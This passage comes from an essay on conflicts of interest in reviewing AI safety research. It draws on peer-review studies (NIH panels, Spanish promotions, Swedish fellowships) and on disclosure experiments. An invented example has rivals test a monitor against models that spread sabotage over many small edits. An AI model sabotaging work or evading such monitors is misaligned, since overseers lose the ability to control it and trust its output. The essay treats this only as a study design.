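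People don't always use corrections to promote themselves. Alex Altair, the researcher who preferred to hire people he knew, commented on his own entry in the 2024 edition. He asked the compilers to remove a problem they thought his work might help solve, because he was only trying to understand such problems better. He also thought they had overstated how pessimistic his assumptions were, and he estimated his team at two people. The compilers made the changes. In 2025 the critiques of sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into interpretable parts, included negative results from Google DeepMind's own interpretability team. The entry on the UK government's theoretical alignment research lists the team's criticism of itself.

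Readers can judge these contributions better if they know who made them. The 2024 edition printed some comments as signed footnotes. Kosoy, for example, called one of the compilers' views "very myopic", and Nora Ammann explained that she would describe guaranteed safe AI differently. A reader who knows that Ammann works on that approach can take her word for what its supporters mean but be more cautious about whether they are right. Readers could not have made that distinction if the compilers had quietly rewritten the entry to suit her.

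Some entries have no obvious person or group to correct them. Arb Research describes the ordinary work of adjusting a model's outputs after training as "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". A small group will notice if a review misstates its one idea, but when a review misdescribes the work of hundreds of engineers at several companies, each may assume that someone else will report the error.

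### Letting critics stay anonymous

Researchers may keep quiet because they have more to lose than to gain from criticizing others' work. Suppose Calder thinks a harsh review has a 5 percent chance of losing her a $100,000 grant. Her expected loss is $5,000, and she may also lose a friend. The review benefits the donors and newcomers who read it, but none of them pays her. Anonymity removes most of the risk, so she doesn't have to be unusually brave to criticize. It could lead reviewers to publish some of the criticism that Larks had heard only by chance in private.

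The obvious drawback of anonymity is that readers can't see a critic's ties. An attack on a laboratory might come from a careful stranger, a competitor or someone the laboratory refused to hire. This matters less when readers can check the claim. AE Studio's correction would have been just as useful without a name, because anyone could open the links and compare the titles. But if a critic reports that a laboratory's managers ignore their safety staff, readers need to know whether the critic could have seen this and whether they left the laboratory on bad terms.

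An editor who knows a pseudonymous critic's identity can check that the critic worked where they claim, then publish a short description of their ties, such as "has worked for a competitor; shares no funder with the laboratory". The field is so small that the description must be fairly vague to avoid identifying the critic. "Left Harrow Lab in 2023" might fit only four people, including Calder, while "has worked for one of the five organisations" might fit hundreds. Readers lose some detail but still learn more than they would from a pseudonym alone.

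The organisation should be able to publish a reply alongside the criticism. Seeing a draft beforehand would let it correct mistakes, but it might also recognise the critic from an anecdote or a turn of phrase. The editor could instead send a list of the draft's factual claims. Most organisations could respond from that list, and the critic's writing style would stay private until publication.

Anonymity protects reviewers only from retaliation. It doesn't make them admire a friend's work any less or stop them sharing the field's assumptions. It also doesn't protect them from anyone who already knows their names. Coefficient Giving knew that it was paying Arb Research, so leaving the compilers' names off the review would not have made it safer for them to criticise Coefficient Giving's grantees.

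Anonymity is harder to justify for praise than for criticism, since few people risk a grant by praising a paper. Anonymous praise is also easier to abuse, because the authors could write it themselves. An editor could reasonably publish unsigned criticism while requiring a name on every favourable review. That would make the published reviews harsher on average, so the editor should announce the rule and readers should not count the unsigned reviews as votes.

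### Pairing reviewers with opposed interests

A rival has good reason to find the flattering errors that researchers leave in their own entries. Eight flattering errors and two unflattering ones remained in the example entry. If a rival reports four-fifths of the flattering errors and one-fifth of the unflattering ones, an average of 1.6 of each will be left. Together, the two readers reduce 20 errors to about three and remove the bias, even though neither was trying to be fair.

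Opposed reviewers can also make grades more useful. Suppose a reviewer who favours a project scores it *s*₁ and a reviewer who would like it to fail scores it *s*₂. If their interests are the only source of error, and *q* is the project's real quality, then

*s*₂ ≤ *q* ≤ *s*₁

A reader can use scores from a supporter and a rival without knowing how large either bias is. If the supporter gives the project 8 and the rival gives it 5, its real quality is somewhere between. If they give it 7 and 6.5, the reader has a fairly precise answer even though both reviewers were biased. Averaging the scores would discard this information. The average of 8 and 5 is right only if the biases are the same size, and a reader who sees only 6.5 can't tell whether the reviewers agreed.

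The argument works only if the two reviewers lean in opposite directions. Rivals within AI safety may disagree about which method deserves money but share a belief that the danger is great, and that belief could raise both their scores. They also share an interest in making the field look productive. The 2024 edition reports a complaint that the length of the list fooled people into thinking there had been a lot of progress. Its compilers published it anyway, with a warning that "activity is not the same as progress". A rival inside the field would be unlikely to raise that objection, because it applies to the rival's work too.

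An editor may also find it hard to tell which way a tie biases a reviewer. The *Shallow Reviews* already contain many criticisms by people with competing approaches. Arb Research lists Ryan Greenblatt as one of the main names in AI control, and also as a critic of guaranteed safe AI, of Anthropic and of a proposal for making AI systems accept correction. But he has also written with Anthropic employees about alignment. One of them, Kyle Fish, works on the welfare of AI models there. An editor who paired Greenblatt with an Anthropic supporter for balance could not assume that the right answer lay between their verdicts. The review identifies many critics only by surname or by the title of their critique, so readers can't check for such ties unless they already know who the critics are.

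Rivals may also go easy on each other if each expects the other to review them next. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published findings from a pilot exercise in which they tested the alignment of each other's models. Each company had a commercial reason to find faults in its competitor's product, but also a reason to be polite, since the competitor was testing its models too. In a state-of-the-field review, an editor could avoid this by arranging reviewers in a circle, so that the first group reviews the second, the second reviews the third, and the third reviews the first. No group would then review its own reviewers, although a group could still hope for a favour later.

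### Making opponents agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and decide in advance which results would count against each of their views. This limits the temptation to explain away an unwelcome result, a bias that pairing reviewers does not address.

Calder could do this with Jonas Veit, an invented opponent who works on a competing method at the Selby Centre, also invented. They disagree about Pell's monitor, which caught 96 percent of crude, single-step sabotage. Calder thinks it would catch at least 85 percent of attempts in which a model spreads its sabotage over many small edits, while Veit thinks it would catch no more than 60 percent. They would write down these predictions, agree on what counts as an attempt and ask someone without a stake in either method to run the test.

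They also need to agree on the size of the test. With 20 separate tasks, the monitor might catch 15 attempts, or 75 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 53 to 89 percent, which includes both predictions, so both could claim that the result was consistent with what they expected. With 100 tasks and the same catch rate, the interval would run from about 66 to 82 percent, which excludes both predictions, and both would have to admit that they had been wrong. If Veit already suspected that his prediction was too low, or Calder that the higher one was too high, either might have preferred the smaller test. Fixing the number of tasks beforehand takes that choice away from them.

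Veit and Calder should publish one set of results and, if they still disagree, separate interpretations. Veit might argue that even 75 percent is too low for a system guarding important software, while Calder might answer that companies would use several monitors at once. Readers could see that they now disagreed about how a company would use the monitor rather than how well it works.

This takes far more work than an ordinary review. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each of around 70 entries. Calder and Veit might need weeks to agree on a test and run it, and they would settle only one claim in one entry. An editor would have to save the method for disputes where a large grant depends on the answer and an experiment could provide it. For the rest of the review, a rival could read the draft for half an hour, which takes much less work and would still catch mistakes that the researchers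 had no reason to report.

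## How much do ties bias insiders, and how much more do insiders know?

Whether a reviewer with ties should judge research depends on how much the ties bias the verdict and how much better the reviewer understands the work than someone without ties. People who want such reviewers to step aside tend to think the bias is large, while those who would let them review after declaring their ties tend to think their knowledge outweighs it. The best measurements come from grant panels and university promotions, where researchers could compare the verdicts with the candidates' publications.

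### Grant panels at the National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards most of its research money on the advice of panels of working scientists. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) matched 93,558 applications for the NIH's main research grant, worth $1.7 million on average, to the panels that judged them. She counted an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

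Simply comparing close applicants with the rest would mislead, because good scientists get more citations and also write better applications. Li instead compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve for four years and write most of the first assessments, while temporary members come in when needed. Permanent members have more influence, but the two groups have similar publication records, and many people serve in both roles at different times. The applicants being compared should therefore be about equally good, so a difference in their success probably comes from having influential reviewers who work on similar things.

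One more close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of a grant by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4 percent. That could reflect favouritism, or it could reflect reviewers recognising good work in their own area. To separate the two, Li estimated an equation that, without its controls, looks like this:

chance of a grant = *a*₁ × closeness + *a*₂ × (closeness × quality) + *a*₃ × quality

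*a*₁ measures bias, the advantage that close applicants get regardless of the quality of their work. *a*₂ measures expertise, and is positive if panels distinguish good applications from bad ones more sharply when a close reviewer is present. Li measured quality by citations to papers the applicant published on the proposed topic soon after the meeting. She could do this for rejected applicants too, because NIH expects so much preliminary work that people often apply with the research nearly finished and publish it even if they are rejected.

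Li found that panel members favored applicants close to them but also knew more about the quality of those applicants' work. The bias raised an applicant's chance of a grant by about 0.5 percentage points for each extra close permanent member, as much as roughly 73 more citations would. Every 100 citations raised that chance by 1.09 points for applicants with a close permanent member, compared with 0.67 points for the others. In Li's simulation of panels that treated close applicants like everyone else, about 2,500 applications changed funding status, and the funded research produced 2 to 3 percent fewer citations and publications.

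The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), is slightly more cautious and concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The advantage went mostly to good applications. In several versions of the test, one more close permanent member raised the chances of the best quarter of applications by 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points and made no clear difference to the worst quarter.

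Li's study is good evidence for letting specialists judge work in their speciality, but it doesn't support letting friends judge each other. NIH rules had already barred an applicant's co-authors, advisers, former students and colleagues from discussing the application or voting on it. Li therefore measured bias only among the remaining reviewers, who worked on related topics.

Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality here, because the scientists who sit on a speciality's panels are among those who cite its papers. If the whole speciality overrates its own work, citations will seem to confirm the panel's judgment. Li tested whether close reviewers might be backing good research that others undervalue and rarely cite. If they were, citations should have predicted success less well for close applicants, but they predicted it better. However, her test can't detect errors that reviewers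 share with the people who cite the work.

Closeness also explained only a little of how well a panel performed. At the median panel, an application one standard deviation better had a 6.3 percent better chance of a grant. Without the effects of closeness, the figure would have been 4.7 percent. At the bottom quarter to third of panels, better applications were less likely to succeed, perhaps because those panels favoured something that goes with fewer citations, such as being new to the field. Finding out what was wrong with the worst panels might improve reviewing more than adjusting the rules on ties.

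Li also worried that a student from a minority group or a rural institution might see a clubby field and never enter it (American Economic Association, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?*, 2017). Counting the citations of funded projects can't measure this loss, because those students would never have applied.

### Why a biased expert can still be useful

Li's paper includes a theoretical model of a reviewer who advises a funder and benefits personally if a particular project is funded. The reviewer recommends the project whenever they expect its quality to exceed the funder's bar minus their bias.

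Suppose, with made-up numbers, that projects are equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 10, and that the funder's money would do 6 points of good elsewhere. Without advice, the funder should reject every project, because the average one is worth 5. An expert who sees quality perfectly but is biased toward funding by 1 point will recommend every project above 5. Those projects average 7.5, so the funder should still follow the advice.

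| Expert's bias | Projects recommended | Average quality of those | Funder's average gain per project considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 6 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Above 5 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Above 3 | 6.5 | 0.35 |
| 4 | Above 2 | 6 | 0 |

A small bias does little harm because it changes the expert's advice only on borderline projects, where the choice hardly matters. The harm rises with the square of the bias. Beyond a bias of 4, the funder would do better to ignore the expert, and an unbiased reviewer with even a little knowledge would be more useful. Whether an insider's knowledge outweighs the bias therefore depends on how strong the tie is, and the NIH study covers only fairly weak ties.

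### Advisers, colleagues and co-authors

Spain seldom enforced conflict-of-interest rules in its centralised exams for academic promotion, so committee members regularly judged their own students and co-authors. A lottery chose the members from the eligible professors in each discipline. Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, used this lottery to study around 30,000 candidacies before about 1,000 committees. Two candidates might each have had one co-author among the eligible professors, but the lottery put only one of those co-authors on the committee. Since chance decided which one, a difference in success between such candidates can't be due to better-connected candidates being better scholars.

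Having a co-author or doctoral adviser on the committee helped a candidate about as much as an extra standard deviation of research output. A weaker tie, such as a committee member who had been one of the candidate's thesis examiners, helped about a quarter as much.

The lottery shows that ties helped people win promotion, but a committee member who knew a candidate might have had good private reasons to vote for them. If so, the research of candidates helped by ties should turn out at least as good as that of others who were promoted. In a draft with the same title, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012) found that candidates promoted through weak ties were later more productive than other promoted candidates, while those promoted through strong ties had worse research records. The published version likewise concludes that bias outweighed knowledge when the evaluator was the candidate's adviser, colleague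 or co-author.

An academic job involves more than research, and an adviser may know that a candidate teaches well or is easy to work with. Some apparent favouritism could therefore be a reasonable judgement about qualities that publications don't show. Still, it would be odd if weak acquaintances passed on useful information about research but close ones didn't.

The Spanish and American results suggest that a reviewer can get much of the useful knowledge without being close to the applicant or candidate. The NIH reviewers had read and used the applicants' papers, and the Spanish examiners who did well knew the candidates slightly. Someone who has supervised a candidate for years knows more, but apparently that didn't make up for the extra loyalty.

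### Ties that survive recusal

The Swedish Medical Research Council barred reviewers from scoring applicants they were associated with, but applicants with ties to reviewers still did better. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold found this while studying whether the council treated women fairly. Council officials refused to release the scores, so the two researchers appealed, and in 1995 a court ruled that the scores were public documents. In *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997), they analysed all 114 applicants for the council's 20 postdoctoral fellowships in 1995.

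Five reviewers rated each applicant's scientific competence from 0 to 4, along with the proposal's relevance and methods. Wennerås and Wold compared the competence ratings with several measures of output, including one that weighted each paper by its journal's citation rate. At equal output, men received 0.21 points more than women, the study's best-known finding. Applicants associated with a committee member received 0.22 points more than applicants of the same sex and output without such a tie.

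An applicant without a tie needed 67 extra publication points, or roughly three more papers in *Nature*, to make up for 0.22 points. The average applicant had only 40 in total. Wennerås and Wold concluded that the supposedly neutral members had raised their scores for a colleague's associate.

Another possible explanation is that applicants from well-connected laboratories had better training, which their publications might not yet show. Productivity, sex, ties and the other factors in the model accounted for 47 percent of the variation in competence ratings, so unmeasured merit could explain much of the rest. The estimate is also imprecise. Only about 14 applicants, or 12 to 13 percent, had a tie, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 29 to 105 publication points.

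Sandstrom (2011) cites one later study that used the same definition of a tie and also found an advantage, but notes that such research is rare because data are lacking. One small study and one follow-up are too little evidence to conclude that recusal is useless, but they suggest that excluding one person from a close group leaves much of the problem in place, because the other members still want to stay on good terms with that person. An editor who recuses a reviewer would do better to choose a replacement who doesn't work with that reviewer.

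### When closeness makes reviewers harsher

Expertise can also make reviewers harsher. In *Intellectual Distance, Novelty, and Resource Allocation in Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's online summary, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise and to highly novel ones. The researchers considered whether evaluators were protecting private interests, for example by marking down competitors, but the pattern of scores didn't fit that explanation. They thought it more likely that people have trouble judging new ideas because their attention and knowledge are limited. Specialists may notice more things that could go wrong.

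This seems to contradict Li, who found that closeness helped applicants, but the two studies measured closeness differently. Li's reviewers had cited the applicant, and scientists mostly cite work they find useful. Boudreau and colleagues measured how near a proposal was to the evaluator's field, and an expert can think that most other people's approaches to a question in their field are hopeless. Li also studied what a committee decided after discussion, while the university experiment recorded individual scores.

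An editor therefore can't tell from a reviewer's subject which way they will be biased. It would help to ask whether the reviewer has built on the authors' work or published criticism of it.

Harsh specialists could also distort a ranking of topics. Suppose interpretability researchers score the interpretability papers, while people from several areas score the papers on a new topic that has no specialists yet. If specialists score half a point lower than other reviewers, interpretability will rank lower even if the papers are equally good. If a few reviewers scored papers in both areas, the editor could see the difference and correct for it.

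### Why the size of the panel matters

So far the comparison has been between one biased insider and one less informed outsider. Panels change it, because averaging several scores removes some errors and leaves others. Suppose reviewer *i* gives a project the score

*s*ᵢ = *q* + *b* + *e*ᵢ

where *q* is true quality, as before, *b* is now a common bias, which every reviewer in the group has, and *e*ᵢ is that reviewer's own random error. If the random errors are independent and have variance σ², the average of *n* scores has a mean squared error of

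*b*² + σ²/*n*

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the panel's score and the truth, and it equals the squared bias plus the variance. Adding reviewers reduces the variance but not the bias.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for AI safety. Insiders have a shared bias of 1 and an error variance of 1. Outsiders have no bias but an error variance of 4, because they understand the work less well. One insider then has a mean squared error of 2 and one outsider has 4, so an editor who can get only one reviewer should choose the insider. The table extends the comparison to more reviewers and to outsiders who have a shared bias of their own.

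| Reviewers | Insiders, one point too high | Outsiders, no bias | Outsiders, half a point too low | Outsiders, one point too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.58 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.40 |

Three unbiased outsiders are as accurate as three insiders, and five are clearly more accurate than five insiders. The insiders' error never falls below 1, however many the editor asks.

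Private friendships and shared funders need different remedies. If one reviewer on a panel of five is the author's friend and adds two points, the average rises by 0.4. On a panel of ten, it rises by only 0.2. But if all the reviewers depend on the same foundation and each adds one point to please it, the average rises by one point whatever the panel's size. Their agreement may even make readers more confident in the wrong score. Reducing that error requires some reviewers with other sources of money.

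Outsiders may share a bias too, for example if they all think that advanced AI is harmless. If their common bias has size *d*, they match the insiders when

*n* = 3 / (1 − *d*²)

If outsiders have a bias of half a point, it takes four of them to match the insiders. If their bias is 0.8 points, it takes nine to do better, and if it is a full point, no number is enough, because they are as biased as the insiders and know less. Recruiting outsiders is worthwhile only if they are less biased than the people they replace, which an editor shouldn't take for granted.

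A mixed panel can do better than either group alone if their biases point in opposite directions. If three insiders score one point too high and two outsiders score one point too low, the biases nearly cancel, and the panel's mean squared error is 0.48, compared with 1.2 for five such insiders and 1.8 for five such outsiders. Five unbiased outsiders would still have a larger error, 0.8, because they know less than the insiders. If the two outsiders also scored one point too high, the mixed panel's error would be 1.44.

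The same model gives a rough limit on how much bias is tolerable. Against unbiased outsiders, insiders are the better choice as long as

*b*² < 3/*n*

so a lone insider can have a bias of up to 1.7 points, but on a panel of five the limit is below 0.8. In a state-of-the-field review, one person usually writes each entry, which favours insiders. A funder that pays for a large panel has less reason to put up with their bias.

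### Rankings

A bias that all reviewers share can matter less when donors only want to know which of two projects is better. Suppose that everyone on a panel depends on the Orrin Foundation, Ines Calder's invented funder, and adds one point to the score of each of its grantees, Harrow Lab and Tarn Group. The extra points cancel, leaving only random error in the gap between the two scores. The variance of that error is 2/*n* for the insiders and would be 8/*n* for outsiders, so the insiders compare the two projects more accurately at any panel size.

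The Selby Centre receives nothing from Orrin, so when the same panel compares Harrow with Selby, only Harrow gets the extra point, and the mean squared error of the gap becomes 1 + 2/*n*. An equally large panel of unbiased outsiders is as accurate with six reviewers and more accurate with seven. The same panel of insiders could thus be the best available judge of two grantees but a poor judge of whether either deserves more money than a project the funder doesn't support. An editor could use insiders to rank projects within a funder's portfolio and bring in other people to compare those projects with ones outside it.

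The model also assumes that random errors are independent, and they often aren't. Five outsiders who all rely on the same hostile newspaper article will make the same mistake, and so will five insiders who discussed the paper with each other. Collecting scores before the reviewers talk keeps at least some of the errors independent.

### What carries over to AI safety

The Spanish result probably applies best to AI safety, because it came from an academic system that covered every discipline and depends only on the ordinary wish to help a student or colleague. But Spanish committees could read a candidate's publications, whereas some AI safety work exists only in drafts or inside companies. A co-author's private knowledge may be more useful for judging that work, but readers are also less likely to catch the co-author exaggerating. It's hard to say which effect is bigger.

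The Swedish finding probably matters in any field small enough that reviewers keep meeting each other. In AI safety, a colleague who replaces a recused reviewer may well know the author too, or expect to work with the recused reviewer next year. The estimate of 0.22 points is not a reliable guide to the size of the effect in AI safety, because it comes from about 14 people applying for fellowships in another subject.

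Li's conclusion that expertise slightly outweighs bias is the hardest to transfer to AI safety, because it depends on citations. A foundation that pays fifty people to work on one safety method and five to work on another will probably produce more citations for the first, even if the second is better. The foundation's reviewers would then look perceptive for having favoured the method it paid for. Li couldn't test for this with NIH data. Most American biomedical laboratories depend mainly on NIH grants, so reviewers and applicants usually share a funder, and Li had hardly any panels without that tie for comparison. The advisers in the FDA votes described earlier did differ in who had paid them, but those payments came from companies with a drug to sell.

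Nobody can observe how much a safety paper reduces the risk, as Larks acknowledged, so waiting longer wouldn't solve the problem. Some things become clear within a few years, such as whether a proof holds, whether others can reproduce an experiment and whether a method still works on newer models, so researchers can measure bias in judgements about these. Nobody has a comparable test for judgements about which research matters most, where insiders have the strongest claim to special knowledge.

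### A study that would measure the bias

An experimenter could test the effect of a shared funder by planting flaws in papers. With the authors' consent, the experimenter would prepare a sound version and a seriously flawed version of each of several unpublished manuscripts. In the flawed version, for example, the researchers might have tuned a monitor on the same examples they used to test it. The acknowledgements would name the Orrin Foundation as a funder in a random half of the copies and name no funder in the rest. Reviewers would know beforehand that some details were false, but not which ones.

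Only some of the reviewers would depend on Orrin. Suppose that reviewers with Orrin grants gave an average of 6.5 out of 10 to papers that thanked Orrin and 6.0 to those that didn't, while the other reviewers gave 5.5 and 5.4. The grantees' higher scores alone wouldn't show bias, because grantees might be more generous to every paper. Thanking Orrin might also be a sign of a better paper, which would explain why even the other reviewers gave those papers 0.1 points more. Subtracting that 0.1 from the grantees' increase of 0.5 leaves 0.4 points as the estimated effect of sharing a funder.

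The experimenter could measure expertise at the same time by comparing how far each group's scores fell when the paper contained a flaw. If insiders took off three points and outsiders took off one, the insiders would be much better at recognising bad work, and a bias of 0.4 points might be worth accepting. This approach uses Li's equation but replaces citations, which may reflect a field's own prejudices, with a known flaw.

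Such a study would need to be fairly large. If scores have a standard deviation of two points, the study would need about 125 reviews in each of the four groups, or 500 in all, to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point effect. Detecting a half-point effect would take about 2,000 reviews in all. These figures assume that every review is independent. If each person reviewed four papers, the study might need more reviews, or it might need fewer because the experimenter could compare scores from the same reviewer.

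Planted flaws can test whether reviewers notice bad work, but not whether they choose the right topics. To test that, funders could use a lottery like the Spanish one. A fund that already relies on panels, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, could draw some panel members at random from a pool of qualified people, record their ties, and compare how often applicants succeeded with and without an associate on the panel. Later replications and failures would give a rough idea of whether the associates had known something useful. The lottery would not reveal any bias that everyone in the pool shared, so the pool would have to include people from outside the field and people with different funders.

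Researchers could get some answers sooner if funders and publishers opened their existing records. The journal publisher PLOS provided the data for research on peer review by Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), which covered co-authorship and bias. NIH destroyed reviewers' individual scores after each meeting, so Li could see only the panel's average and had to infer who had influenced it. An AI safety funder that averages its advisers' votes can avoid this problem by keeping each vote and a list of the adviser's ties at the time.

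## Do readers correct for a declared tie?

Measuring a reviewer's bias helps readers only if they adjust for it. They have to notice a declared tie, work out which way it biases the review, and discount the review by about the right amount. The reviewer also must not become more biased because they declared the tie. In studies, mostly of students and doctors, people often fail at these steps.

### Advisers who disclose

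Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students act as either estimators or advisers in a task about the value of jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. According to Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, there were 147 students and six jars, and any disclosure appeared in large, bold, underlined type directly below the suggestion.

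| What advisers earned money for | Did estimators know? | Average advice | Compared with the true average of $18.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | Yes | $16.48 | $1.68 too low |
| High estimates | No | $20.16 | $2.00 too high |
| High estimates | Yes | $24.16 | $6.00 too high |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when estimators knew about the conflict. Estimators who had read the disclosure needed to discount the advice by about $4 more than those who hadn't to be equally accurate, but on average they didn't discount it enough. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that disclosure lowered estimators' earnings and raised advisers' earnings.

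Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or they may feel that misleading someone is acceptable once that person has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested both explanations. They found strong support for the second, as participants thought biased advice was less unethical if a disclosure came first. The evidence for the first was mixed. Many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less because they expected estimators to see through obvious bias. The main result held when the researchers replaced the coins with house prices in Pittsburgh.

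Unlike these advisers, who earned money by misleading a stranger, someone who reviews AI safety research usually hopes that readers will trust the next review too. That concern for reputation may not protect readers enough. For *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and still concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse. They also thought mandatory disclosure might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients, but AI safety reviewers have had few competitors.

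Readers also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In an experiment that Cain and Moore had not yet written up, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to guess high, and others that it came from a person who wanted them to guess low. A third group read that the number was random, and a fourth got a vague warning that someone "may have been trying to get you to answer one way or another". Students who saw high suggestions gave answers about 0.7 standard deviations above those who saw low ones, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

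This counts against disclosures like Ines Calder's, which give the likely direction of each tie. Students who knew the direction did no better than students given the vague warning, much like Larks's blanket statement. But the experiment had only about 14 students for each combination of suggestion and warning, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

A second opinion worked better. In the 2011 studies, people took advice from a single adviser with a conflict almost at face value, but gave it less weight if they also heard from an adviser without one. Loewenstein and colleagues found that this required nearly perfect conditions. People had to see both pieces of advice at once and know which adviser had the conflict, and the biased advice had to be clearly biased. An editor could print the grade from a reviewer with a tie next to the grade from one without and label both, but couldn't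 make a subtle bias obvious, and readers need the most help with subtle bias.

### Trusting advice less and following it more

A disclosure can lower trust in advice and still make people more likely to take it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain showed this in six experiments in *The Burden of Disclosure*. In the die-roll studies, which Loewenstein and colleagues summarise, people chose between two dice that offered different prizes. One die was worth more than twice as much on average, and about 92 percent of people in pilot tests preferred it. Some advisers would win a prize only if the chooser picked the worse die.

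When advisers recommended the worse die, 52 percent of choosers took it if they didn't know about the adviser's interest, and 81 percent took it if the adviser disclosed that interest. Choosers who heard the disclosure said they trusted the advice less, but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Refusing after a disclosure can look like accusing the adviser of corruption. People resisted bad advice better when they chose in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict from someone other than the adviser.

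Most readers of a state-of-the-field review already have those protections because they read it alone and at their own pace, but a grantmaker who commissions a review and then discusses it with the reviewer does not. If the two also have friends in common, the grantmaker may find it awkward to say that a declared friendship makes the favourable verdict less convincing. An editor could reduce this pressure by telling the grantmaker about the ties separately.

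Disclosure can also increase trust. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers took a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and were more persuaded by the blogger, though less so if they stopped to think about it. This could easily happen in AI safety, where being a former Anthropic employee is both a tie and a qualification.

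### Doctors and journal reviewers

In an experiment on funding disclosure, doctors marked down research when they learned that a drug company had paid for it. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues wrote abstracts for trials of three invented drugs, varying the trial's rigour and the funding disclosure. They presented the abstracts to 503 internists, doctors who specialise in adult medicine. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), 269 took part, and they knew the purpose of the study.

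The doctors could tell strong methods from weak ones. But regardless of a trial's quality, they rated it as less rigorous, had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug if industry had funded the trial. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health.

The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reports that this result worried the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funding and were concerned that even large, well-designed trials had lost credibility. The NEJM commentary's title supports the doctors. Some discount seems right, because industry-funded trials are more likely to favour the sponsor even after researchers allow for quality. But the experiment can't show whether the doctors discounted by the right amount, since the drugs were fictional and had no true effects to compare with. The coin-jar experiment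 could show that estimators discounted too little because the jars had a true value.

Journal reviewers made no visible adjustment for declared conflicts in their normal work. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, covering 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts submitted between June 2014 and January 2018. Some reviewers of a manuscript received its authors' declarations of conflicts and others did not. The main analysis used only manuscripts with at least one completed review of each kind, so differences in manuscript quality couldn't explain a difference between the two groups of reviews. The journal hid authors' names, so reviewers had little chance to guess the ties.

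On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score was 2.74 with the declarations and 2.70 without. For manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, it was 2.96 with the declarations and 2.85 without. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in this second group runs from −0.05 to 0.26, so if the declarations lowered these scores at all, they probably lowered them by at most 0.05 points on average.

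Reviewers nevertheless believed they could correct for a declared conflict. In a follow-up survey, John and colleagues showed the declarations to reviewers who hadn't seen them and asked what scores they would have given with that information. They asked the other reviewers what scores they would have given without it. The hypothetical scores averaged 2.67, compared with 2.69 for the real ones. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that reviewers had no clear guidelines on how a conflict should change their evaluation. They may also have thought that who funds a study doesn't affect whether its method is sound. The trial shows that reviewers didn't adjust their scores, but it doesn't show that they should have.

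The studies' results differ partly because some made the tie more prominent than others. Kesselheim's doctors knew that the study was about funding, and probably knew that suspicion of drug companies was the respectable answer. John's reviewers were assessing one real paper and got the declarations in a separate email. John and colleagues cite an earlier study that showed each participant only one abstract, to make the study's purpose less obvious, and also found no effect on credibility. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, similarly argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

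The coin-jar studies also gave advisers a chance to react to the disclosure. A medical author fills in the declaration after writing the paper, and in John's trial the manuscript was the same whether or not the reviewer saw the declaration. Calder would know about her disclosures while writing her review, so she could react as the advisers did. Her readers would probably behave more like John's reviewers, since few people think mainly about funding while reading a long survey. Nobody has tested this on readers of AI safety reviews. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that they will adjust too little than that they will adjust correctly.

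### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Readers can't adjust for a tie they don't know about. In November 2024 the non-profit research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark, or set of test problems for scoring AI models. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. On 20 December OpenAI introduced its o3 model, which it said had solved 25.2 percent of the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and that no previous model had solved more than 2 percent of it.

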